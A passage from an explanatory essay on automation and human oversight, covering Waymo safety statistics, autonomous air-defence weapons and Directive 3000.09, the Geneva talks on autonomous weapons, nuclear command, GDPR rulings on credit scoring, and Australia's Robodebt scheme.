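| IIHS | 50 million | Serious enough to report to police | 68% | 59–75% |

The improvement varies by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions were 96 per cent below the expected number, at 15 instead of 404, but rear-end injury crashes were only 48 per cent below and now make up nearly half of the total. Waymo counts every crash regardless of fault.

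With chance mostly ruled out, the harder problem is estimating a comparable crash rate for human drivers. Waymo uses police crash records and traffic counts for ordinary passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100 miles. A robotaxi that crashes after 100 miles therefore has the same crash rate as each of them.

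Human drivers don't report every crash, so Waymo raises their injury crash rate by assuming that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported. That figure is a national estimate and may be wrong for these cities. Without the adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 per cent. Waymo makes no such adjustment for crashes that cause serious injuries or set off airbags, which probably makes its results there look slightly worse than they should.

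The benchmark also includes drunk drivers, tired drivers and old cars. A sober person with a new car might reasonably want a different comparison. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober people drive. It worked with the insurer Swiss Re on a comparison with newer cars over 25 million miles, which found 90 per cent fewer injury claims for Waymo. Against all cars the figure was 92 per cent, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference.

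Another objection is that an empty robotaxi has no one inside to be hurt, which must lower the injury figures somewhat. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes that set them off fell by the same 82 per cent.

Some gaps in the comparison are harder to correct. The figures can't be adjusted for the time of day, and none of the five areas gets much snow, so the figures are a poor guide to how the cars would perform in a Denver winter. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars keep to urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The comparison also excludes crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, such as a collision between two other cars caused by a stalled robotaxi, as police data on human drivers generally would. It also leaves out incidents that aren't crashes, such as a robotaxi blocking a fire engine.

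The study by IIHS, which is independent of Waymo, found a smaller but still large improvement. Its researchers reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which left 64 involving driverless Waymos. Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures cover different years and kinds of crash, and Waymo weights its human benchmark towards busy districts, which may raise the benchmark there.

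IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because companies have to report crashes but not miles driven, and the others kept their mileage private. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types across all companies. Its results on junctions and single-vehicle crashes are in the same direction as IIHS's, but they can't show whether any one company's cars are safer than human drivers.

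### Why proof about deaths comes after release

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. Americans were dying on the roads at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles. If the cars had no deaths at all, the rule of three used earlier for Utah's refills gives the distance needed for 95 per cent confidence:

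3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles.

In 2020, Waymo analysed 6.1 million miles driven with trained operators, about a forty-fifth of that distance. At the fleet's pace in early 2026, covering the full distance would take about 16 months, but only because thousands of cars were already carrying the public. A company can hardly gather this evidence before release, because operating a fleet large enough to produce it would in effect be a public release.

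Waymo has now driven almost exactly RAND's 275 million miles, but this doesn't settle how its death rate compares with that of human drivers. RAND's figure assumes no deaths, and a single death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. The national death rate also includes fast rural roads and freeways, which Waymo's figures leave out. Waymo says it still has too few miles to compare deaths in the areas where it operates. Its software has also changed many times, so the total reflects a series of software versions more than any single one.

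Before release, a developer has to rely on indirect evidence. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. Such tests are useful for crashes that engineers already know about, but they wouldn't have revealed a queue of cars waiting for a remote agent at dark junctions.

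Waymo also cites a RAND model in which releasing cars that are slightly safer than people prevents more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. The argument is strong if the cars are safer at the start, but test miles can't establish that they cause fewer deaths. Less severe crashes provide earlier evidence because they are common, and a difference as large as Waymo's can be detected quickly. That evidence now makes a good case for Waymo's cars, though the case was much weaker in 2020, when the first passengers rode in them.

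Late on 7 August 2026, a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and an empty Waymo in the opposite lane then struck him, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). The robotaxi had slowed down, and *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that it wasn't to blame. The crash began much as Cruise's had. Waymo compares crashes regardless of fault, so a death like this would count against its cars, but the published figures cover five areas that don't yet include Dallas.

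## Air defence and autonomous weapons

Armed forces let machines fire on their own long before driverless taxis carried passengers. They started with air defence because it leaves so little time to respond. A ship may be hit while its crew waits, whereas a robotaxi that can't interpret the road can usually stop until it gets advice.

Because the Earth is curved, a ship's radar can't detect a missile skimming the waves until it comes over the horizon. The distance at which it appears, in kilometres, is roughly

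4.1 × (√radar height + √missile height),

with both heights in metres. If the radar is 20 metres up and the missile flies at 5 metres, the distance is about 28 kilometres. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second covers that in a little over 90 seconds, and one travelling at 900 metres per second in about 30. In that time the crew has to notice the missile, decide that it is hostile, choose a weapon and fire. If they rely on a gun that opens fire at 1.5 kilometres, it has five seconds to stop the slower missile and less than two to stop the faster one. An attacker can also send ten missiles at once.

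### From recommending a target to firing on it

The crews of three American air-defence systems can choose how much each system does alone. Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun with its own radar, is a warship's last defence. Aegis is a combat system that connects a ship's radar to its longer-range missiles. Patriot is a land-based battery with a radar, a control station and several missile launchers.

| System | A person must approve the shot | The system fires unless a person stops it |
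|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | Manual operation | Automatic mode: searches, tracks, fires and checks for a hit |
| Aegis | Manual and semi-automatic modes | "Auto-special" mode: fires at tracks that meet preset criteria |
| Patriot | Semi-automatic mode: recommends targets | Automatic mode: engages tracks it classifies as threats |

On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the middle column is level 5 or below and the right-hand column is level 6. The bank loan with a five o'clock deadline was also at level 6, but here the deadline may be a few seconds away.

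Much of the human judgement in automatic mode therefore happens beforehand. An Aegis crew sets operating limits by writing rules about the speed, height and direction of the objects the system may fire on, and a hard-stop switch can block firing altogether.

It is hard to say whether a given weapon is autonomous because the answer depends so much on its mode. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* points out that a single gun system for shooting down rockets and mortar shells can meet several of the US military's official definitions, depending on how its crew sets it.

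### The Patriot incidents of 2003

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado aircraft and killed its two crew. Two days later a Patriot battery locked on to a US F-16, and a week after that a Patriot missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, according to SpaceNews' *Congress Wants More Details on Missile Defense Work*. The F-16 survived, and its pilot fired on the battery, mistaking it for an enemy missile site.

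In that war, Patriot was assigned to stop ballistic missiles and could also defend itself against *anti-radiation missiles*, which home in on radars. It was not assigned to shoot at aircraft, so classifying the two aircraft correctly would have protected both. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, found that the system had classified one as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile.

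A British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had covered generic threats more than false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The classification rule was also too broad, because engineers had based it on anti-radiation missiles from around the world.

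The crew had a minute to object, which would have been enough if they had not had so little information to check the machine against. Military aircraft carry equipment that identifies them as friendly by answering a coded radio signal, but it "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. According to MIT Technology Review, Patriot batteries also had little or no contact with the radar planes that were tracking friendly aircraft and could have told the batteries to hold fire.

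The board's third criticism was that the operating procedure was largely automatic. That suits a heavy missile attack, which the crews had trained for, but Iraq's was light. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the software mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of all alarms would be false. If Iraq had fired 200 missiles, the same error rate would have made only 2 per cent of alarms false. As with the eye-screening software, the reliability of Patriot's results depends on how common real targets are.

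The board still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it defended and hit at least eight, and none of the nine did any damage. The board wanted crews to have more oversight and control of the system's major actions.

More human control isn't enough by itself to prevent mistaken attacks. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's system correctly showed the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them, and the captain gave the order to fire.

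### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) sets its policy on autonomy in weapons in Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

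The central rule in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive doesn't say what level is appropriate. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls this a missed opportunity to clear up an ambiguity in the original directive, and the Arms Control Association made the same complaint. Leaving the phrase open allows for different roles, since a sailor supervising Phalanx and an officer planning an air strike can't exercise judgement in the same way. But it also leaves the department to decide whether it has followed its own rule, and a commander who switches on an automatic mode and watches may well satisfy it.

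The directive requires realistic testing of every weapon it covers and determines which ones need an extra review by senior officials, once before formal development and again before the military fields them. It doesn't ban any weapons, as Lawfare explains, though many people think it does. Mines and unguided munitions are outside its scope.

Supervised defensive systems are exempt from the senior review. A weapon qualifies if an operator supervises it, it targets objects rather than people, and it protects a crewed base or vehicle from attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. The 2023 version extended the exemption to the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The exemption fits Phalanx well, since objects approaching a warship at missile speed are almost always missiles. It fits Patriot less well, because an aircraft counts as an object even though it may carry people.

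The review may not have stopped much in practice. A department spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it, and the deputy defence secretary can waive most of it "in cases of urgent military need". According to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, Congress has since required the defence secretary to report any waiver to it within 30 days, including the reason and how long the waiver will last.

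A memorandum that President Trump signed on 5 June 2026 gave the department 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the text every year, as DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports. Senator Ruben Gallego objected that this was too little time to analyse the risks. Gallego (2026) warned that an adversary has a motive to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing friendly fire or civilian deaths, because such incidents could lead a host country to withdraw US access to its bases. The deadline passed on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the department has finished the new version.

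### The dispute with Anthropic

Directive 3000.09 restricts the armed forces. In early 2026 the department fell out with Anthropic over whether a supplier can restrict them too.

Anthropic's contract included safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States. The department wanted suppliers to accept "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop the two safeguards, and in February and March the department took actions against the company that included labelling it a risk to the military's supply chain. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls these actions coercive and unprecedented.

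Anthropic argued that current models aren't reliable enough to run autonomous weapons without a person, though it didn't object to such weapons in principle. The department replied that it already had to obey the law, and that a private company shouldn't decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out.

Both sides had a point. An elected government is accountable for its wars in a way that a software company is not, and a commander can't plan around a tool whose maker might object partway through an operation. But the maker knows best where a general-purpose model fails, and "lawful" is a loose limit because no US law bans autonomous weapons and the department can rewrite its own directive.

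The June memorandum supported the government's position. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), contracts must prevent suppliers from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval, and agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. Commanders remain personally accountable. The customer alone therefore decides what the systems are permitted to do, much as HubSpot's business customers decide what their agents can access.

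### The military case for autonomy, and the replies

Speed is the oldest argument for letting weapons act on their own, and for missile defence hardly anyone disputes it. The war in Ukraine has added jamming as a second argument. Most drones there need a radio link to a pilot, which jamming can cut, but a drone that can finish its attack alone still works when the link fails. An official whose office rewrote the directive argues in War on the Rocks that jamming makes AI-enabled weapons a necessity.

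Autonomy can also let an army fly more drones than it has pilots. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, due to begin operating by 1 October 2027, to build and sustain cheap uncrewed forces on a large scale. Its mission includes "winning the cost exchange", according to the memo reported in Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. US leaders have also said that they may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if their competitors do, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes.

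The same jamming that is used to justify autonomy also stops operators from calling off an attack. Phalanx's crew sit beside the gun and can stop it, whereas a drone beyond radio contact has no supervisor. The people who launch it have to get all its instructions right beforehand, including what it should do if a school bus arrives.

The case for automatic missile defence also doesn't carry over easily to attacks on people. Few harmless objects fly towards a warship at several hundred metres per second. But a person in a field who appears to be a soldier may be surrendering, wounded or actually a farmer, and radar can't distinguish between these cases.

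Such attacks have already happened. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten drones that hit a field near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, about two years earlier and killed at least two soldiers, probably the first deaths of this kind. The drones' maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, said that AI had identified the targets: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". If the drones kill everything in the chosen area, the safety of the attack depends almost entirely on the person who chose the area. That person can make a real decision if the field holds only soldiers and the drones fly immediately, but the decision becomes a poor one if the drones search for targets for hours over ground where people come and go. Castellanos-Jankiewicz also reports that autonomous weapons killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

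Supporters of autonomy can answer that people kill civilians too, and that a machine doesn't panic, as the crew of the Vincennes may have done. This could be right, but it needs evidence like Waymo's crash figures, and armies don't publish anything comparable.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 member states. In November 2026 they met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate binding rules. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), they agreed instead that an expert group would "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028. They postponed the decision on whether it will be binding.

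Most governments wanted more. Løvold reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) that 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution on the subject in October. Campaigners counted 98 countries that supported or were open to a binding agreement. But the convention works by consensus, so any country can block a decision. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that the laws of war already cover these weapons. Supporters of a treaty replied that those laws were not written with automated targeting in mind.

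Løvold, who works for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, describes the last night in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). At about two in the morning, the draft said that states would "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected, and by half past three the verb and the prohibitions had been removed. In September, a requirement that a person check a target before a strike had been removed from an earlier draft of the rules, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN (2026).

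In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome of the talks a "significant achievement" but also described it as a glass half full or half empty. The experts will at least have to write a text. Much of the work will be on definitions, since even within the United States officials and companies can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, as Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

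### How narrow decisions could add up to a catastrophe

A gun that fires at the wrong aircraft can kill the people in it, but much larger disasters could come from many systems that each do a narrow job as designed.

Suppose two hostile countries fly armed drones along a disputed border. Each has software that keeps 20 per cent more drones in the air than it detects on the other side, which seems a sensible precaution. The two programs take turns to update, one every ten seconds. If the first country has 10 drones up, the second launches 12, the first raises its number to about 14, and so on. After n updates the number is

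10 × 1.2ⁿ.

After three minutes, or 18 updates, it is 266. A general who looks at the screen for the first time sees hundreds of enemy drones massing at the border, although neither program has malfunctioned and nobody has ordered a build-up. If the rules also let a drone fire back when another fires, one stray shot could start a battle before anyone has time to intervene.

If each program kept 20 per cent fewer drones than the other side, the numbers would shrink. The danger therefore depends on how the two rules combine, which neither country can test because each keeps its rules secret. A fixed cap on how many drones can launch without a commander's approval would break the cycle. But it would also leave a country temporarily outnumbered in a real attack, so both might be reluctant to set a low cap.

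Something like this has happened in finance. On 6 May 2010 US share prices fell by about 9 per cent and regained most of the loss within roughly half an hour, while trading programs reacted to one another's sales. An automatic five-second pause in one futures market helped stop the fall. Two armed forces have no common exchange that could impose a pause on both.

Disaster can also come more slowly, with a person in charge of every strike. Suppose a system recommends 1,000 targets, one in ten of them wrong, and an officer spends 20 seconds on each, finishing the list in under six hours. If they catch a fifth of the mistakes, 80 strikes will still hit the wrong people or buildings. A staff that prepared ten targets a day by hand with the same error rate would make one mistake a day. The directive wouldn't count the system as an autonomous weapon, because it is formally advisory and a person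 approves each attack, but automation bias makes that approval an even weaker check.

Armies already use software to help choose targets. Sputnik (2026), a Russian state outlet and so a weak source on this subject, relayed Western reports that US forces had used a targeting platform that included Anthropic's Claude in planning operations against Iran. If that is right, the safeguard at the centre of Anthropic's dispute wouldn't have applied, because it concerned weapons that act without a person. The same article says the US military expects, in its revised targeting doctrine, to move from actions that people start to actions that AI starts under human control. Gallego's questions to the department covered targeting recommendations as well as weapons. That seems right, because a bad recommendation can kill as many people as a bad automatic shot.

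### Nuclear weapons

In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the two countries' first joint statement of this kind. It is a political statement rather than a treaty, has no means of verification, and doesn't define human control.

The statement also covers only one stage of the work. In the terms of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, the two leaders kept decision selection for people but made no promise about information acquisition or analysis. An AI system could detect a launch, estimate how likely it is to be real and recommend a response, and a president with minutes to choose would still be in control under the statement. The Patriot crew were in the same position, since they also made the decision themselves.

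The United States, Britain and France had gone further in 2022, when they promised to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. That wording covers at least some of the warning and advice. China and Russia didn't join them. A US law of December 2024 made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear orders. That policy again concerns the end of the process. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a non-binding resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control.

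Human judgment may have mattered most in missile warning. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a false alarm. He thought a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles, and he distrusted the system because it was new. The satellites had probably mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches.

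Petrov's reasons came from outside the system's data. Software could include a rule about small attacks if someone had thought of it in advance, and better sensors would produce fewer false alarms. But every warning of a nuclear attack since 1945 has been false, so engineers have no real attack on which to train or test the software and can only simulate one. An officer who has seen such a system correctly report no launches for twenty years will have little idea how far to trust it when it reports one.

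## Credit scores, benefit debts and the law on automated decisions

Almost everyone applies for a loan, a phone contract or a benefit at some point. Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has limited how far organisations may automate decisions on these applications. Much of the argument about Article 22 concerns the word "solely" in its phrase "based solely on automated processing".

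### What Article 22 covers

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, sets out three conditions for this right to apply. There must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects on the person or affect them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The court treats the right as a ban, so an organisation can break the law even if nobody objects.

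The ban has exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. If the exception comes from a national law, that law has to provide the safeguards.

The right to human intervention is a form of retrospective review, but it covers only decisions that somebody complains about. For example, a loan applicant who gives up and borrows from a relative gets no review.

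Of the bank's four arrangements described at the start, the one that pays out at once clearly falls under Article 22. The one with a five o'clock deadline probably does too, because a clerk who is out for the afternoon hasn't taken part in the decision. If the clerk has to click "accept", the decision is no longer solely automated on a literal reading, however little thought the clerk gives it.

### The SCHUFA judgment

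SCHUFA is a German credit agency. It scores people on how likely they are to repay a loan, based on the past behaviour of others with similar characteristics. It sells these scores to lenders and other companies.

A lender refused a loan to a woman the court calls OQ after receiving negative information from the credit agency SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the actual decisions, in effect claiming that its system was advisory.

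The regional data protection regulator declined to act against SCHUFA, so OQ took the regulator to court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the EU court whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision.

The EU court ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the judges found the concept broad enough to include the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that the scoring by SCHUFA, a German credit agency, was automated. As for the effect on applicants, the Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low.

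The judges also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score. The bank couldn't explain it either, because lenders generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates it. Two companies could therefore avoid the law by dividing the work between them.

This makes nominal human approval much less useful as a defence. The court placed the decision at an earlier stage, where no person was involved, and didn't examine how carefully anyone at the bank had read the application. A clerk's signature at the end therefore doesn't change the status of the score.

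Under the ruling, however, the same score can be a decision when SCHUFA sends it to one lender and only advice when it goes to another that seriously weighs other evidence, so SCHUFA's legal position depends on how lenders use its scores. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the EU court took its account of how lenders use them from the German court. The worry about a loophole also concerned two separate companies. If a bank runs its own model and a clerk signs the refusals, someone still has to work out whether the clerk had any real influence on the decision.

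### Proving that the score decided

A refused applicant can't find out how much the score mattered to the bank's decision, so German courts have responded with presumptions. LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), a regional court's judgment, presumes that a lender that pays for scores relies on them, unless there is evidence to the contrary.

On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice adopted a test based on timing. Pfitzer (2026), in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*, explains that the applicant must show that the agency sent a score to a company and that the company made an unfavourable decision at around the same time. The courts then presume that the score was decisive, and the agency has to rebut this.

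The judges rejected the argument that banks must, by law, assess creditworthiness for themselves, because that duty doesn't show how much weight the score carries in practice. The same reasoning could apply to any workplace where the rules require independent judgement but staff have little time for each case.

The ruling also has a drawback for the public, who can demand an explanation of how the agency calculated a score only if the score played a decisive part in a decision about a contract. Hubrig (2026) objects in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* that this reduces a right to information to a way to limit damage afterwards, and argues that citizens should be able to question these systems before they lose a flat or a loan. The objection is a good one, although people can still ask what data an agency holds about them and have mistakes corrected before they apply for anything.

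Scoring continues in Germany, where a new section 37a of the data protection act came into force on 20 November 2026. Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026), a position paper from the country's data protection authorities, describes the section as a further exception to the Article 22 ban. The section restricts which information a score may use, and the authorities want companies to take those restrictions into account even when a person makes the final decision.

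### What an explanation must contain

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet. The customer wanted to know why. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's summary of its ruling, states that the agency must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how.

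The court suggests telling people how far different data would have changed the result. Giving them the algorithm isn't enough, because few people could understand it. Suppose the bank lends only when its model puts the risk of default at 6 per cent or less, and it refuses an applicant at 7 per cent. It could tell her that the estimate would have been 5 per cent without a March phone bill listed as unpaid. If she did pay that bill, she would know which record to dispute.

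An agency that considers part of the explanation a trade secret has to show that part to a regulator or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. National law can't give trade secrets automatic priority.

The German ruling of October 2026 applied these principles to a letter in which SCHUFA had listed a man's scores. In scores given to the same bank, his estimated chance of meeting his obligations ranged from 2.13 to 22.43 per cent, and the letter did not explain why. According to Pfitzer, the judges held that when someone has a right to an explanation, the agency must address such obvious discrepancies and explain how it weighs different types of data. They sent the case back to a lower court to establish, among other things, whether the man had that right.

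They also held that the GDPR doesn't entitle people to know how scientifically reliable a scoring model is. An applicant may therefore learn exactly how an unpaid bill lowered a score but not whether the score predicts anything, which someone else has to check.

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people who had received benefits, many of whom owed nothing. The scheme, known as Robodebt, used a simple rule and no machine learning.

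People on benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight, because their payment depended on that fortnight's earnings. The tax office had annual figures. As Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare* explains, the Department of Human Services used the tax data to look for overpayments. The department spread a person's income evenly across the year and compared the result with the fortnightly reports.

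Suppose a benefit pays $600 a fortnight. Recipients can earn $150 a fortnight and keep the full benefit, but they lose 50 cents of it for every dollar they earn above that. (The real rules were more complicated.) A student earns nothing in one fortnight and $2,000 in the next.

| | Actual earnings | Correct benefit | Averaged earnings | Benefit based on the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fortnight | $0 | $600 | $1,000 | $175 |
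| Second fortnight | $2,000 | $0 | $1,000 | $175 |
| Total | $2,000 | $600 | $2,000 | $350 |

The student reported everything truthfully and received the correct $600. Going by the averaged figures, she seems to have been owed only $350, so she gets a demand to repay $250.

Averaging can also produce errors in the other direction. If she had earned $1,000 in the second fortnight instead of $2,000, the correct total would have been $775, but averaging would have given $850. That error wouldn't produce a debt notice. The scheme was meant to recover overpayments, so the errors that affected people were the ones that went against them.

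The method works only if earnings are steady. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report for the public inquiry, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that steady earnings are unlikely for people without standard full-time jobs. They are especially unlikely for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

A mismatch between tax data and fortnightly reports is still a reasonable cause to look more closely. Before Robodebt, staff investigated mismatches and could ask an employer for pay records. The new scheme largely removed this step and instead asked recipients to explain the difference. If they didn't reply or couldn't prove their earnings, the department could use the average to calculate a debt. This put the burden of proof on recipients, when it should have been on the department. The scheme covered payments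 as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's banking regulator, so some people needed payslips that were years old.

Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that the government raised a total of A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. That is roughly A$4,000 each. The public was heavily criticising the scheme by the end of 2016, but the government kept it going until November 2019, when it announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income.

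A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023. The library summary of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme states that the department's use of averaging was inaccurate and unlawful. On the day the report was released, Australia's prime minister, Albanese, quoted its description of Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023) notes that the report also strongly criticised the offices of the national ombudsman and the information commissioner, two of the bodies that might have stopped the scheme.

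The Robodebt rule couldn't plan, learn or read a letter, but it could put people into debt because officials had connected it to the debt notices and removed most of the checks in between. A more capable system wouldn't necessarily have helped, because an annual total doesn't contain the fortnightly amounts and no AI model could have recovered them from that figure. It might have produced more convincing guesses, which recipients would have found harder to dispute.

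Having an official sign each debt notice wouldn't have helped much either, because an official who saw only the averaged figures would have found the arithmetic correct. The check that worked was asking an employer what the person had earned and when, because it brought in information the software lacked.

### Laws that allow approvals but not refusals

Some laws let software approve a request but leave refusals to people. Under California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, health insurers may use AI to handle requests for treatment. But only a doctor or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or change care on the grounds that it isn't medically necessary.

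Section 37 of Germany's data protection act takes a similar approach to insurance claims. An insurer may decide a claim automatically if the decision grants the customer's request. The German rule is a little looser, because software may also refuse all or part of a claim by applying a binding scale of medical fees, provided the customer can then ask for a person to step in. Applying a fee scale takes much less judgement than deciding whether someone needs an operation.

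Such rules suit insurance because the two kinds of mistake harm different people. If the software wrongly approves a scan, the insurer, which chose the software, loses money. A wrong refusal may leave a patient who had no say in that choice without treatment.

The rule works badly in fields where an approval can hurt the applicant. Doctronic's system in Utah never refuses a prescription renewal on its own, but wrongly renewing a blood thinner could do far more harm than a delay. Approving a loan can also hurt an applicant who can't repay it. Even approving a benefit can do harm, if the government pays it automatically and demands it back five years later.

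Reserving refusals for people also leaves the software with considerable influence. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests. Its software approves 850 immediately, marks the other 150 "criteria not met" and sends them to a doctor. The doctor makes every refusal, as the law requires, but knows from the mark what answer to expect, and the 150 patients wait while the others get their treatment. If the insurer raises the threshold for automatic approval, more patients wait, even though the software refuses nobody. Hiding the mark until the doctor has reached a view would make the check more independent but take more time.

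### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

Article 22 concerns whether a person took part in a decision, while Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is more about whether a person could have intervened. Article 14 applies to *high-risk* systems, which include software for assessing people's creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits.

Makers have to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Another article requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

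For most systems, these rules don't require a person to approve each case. Under Article 14, a bank could pay out loans automatically if trained staff could follow what the software was doing and intervene. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people from a distance, such as by their faces. With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Utah treats the first acne prescriptions the same way.

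These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for credit and benefits, but an amendment that came into force that July postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates for high-risk systems are 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules. Until December 2027, a refused borrower in the EU has to rely mainly on the GDPR.

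### Changes to the rules on automated decisions

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through a 2025 Act. Under the new provisions, headed *Automated individual decision-making*, a decision counts as solely automated unless a person played a "meaningful" part in making it. The rules should therefore still cover a decision that a clerk accepts without reading anything. Courts and regulators will have to work out how much review counts as meaningful.

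The same Act allows more automation. The old general ban now applies mainly to decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records. Organisations can automate most other important decisions if they tell the people affected and let them respond, contest the result and obtain human intervention. Organisations therefore have less reason to pass off automated decisions as human ones, which the Act also makes harder to do.

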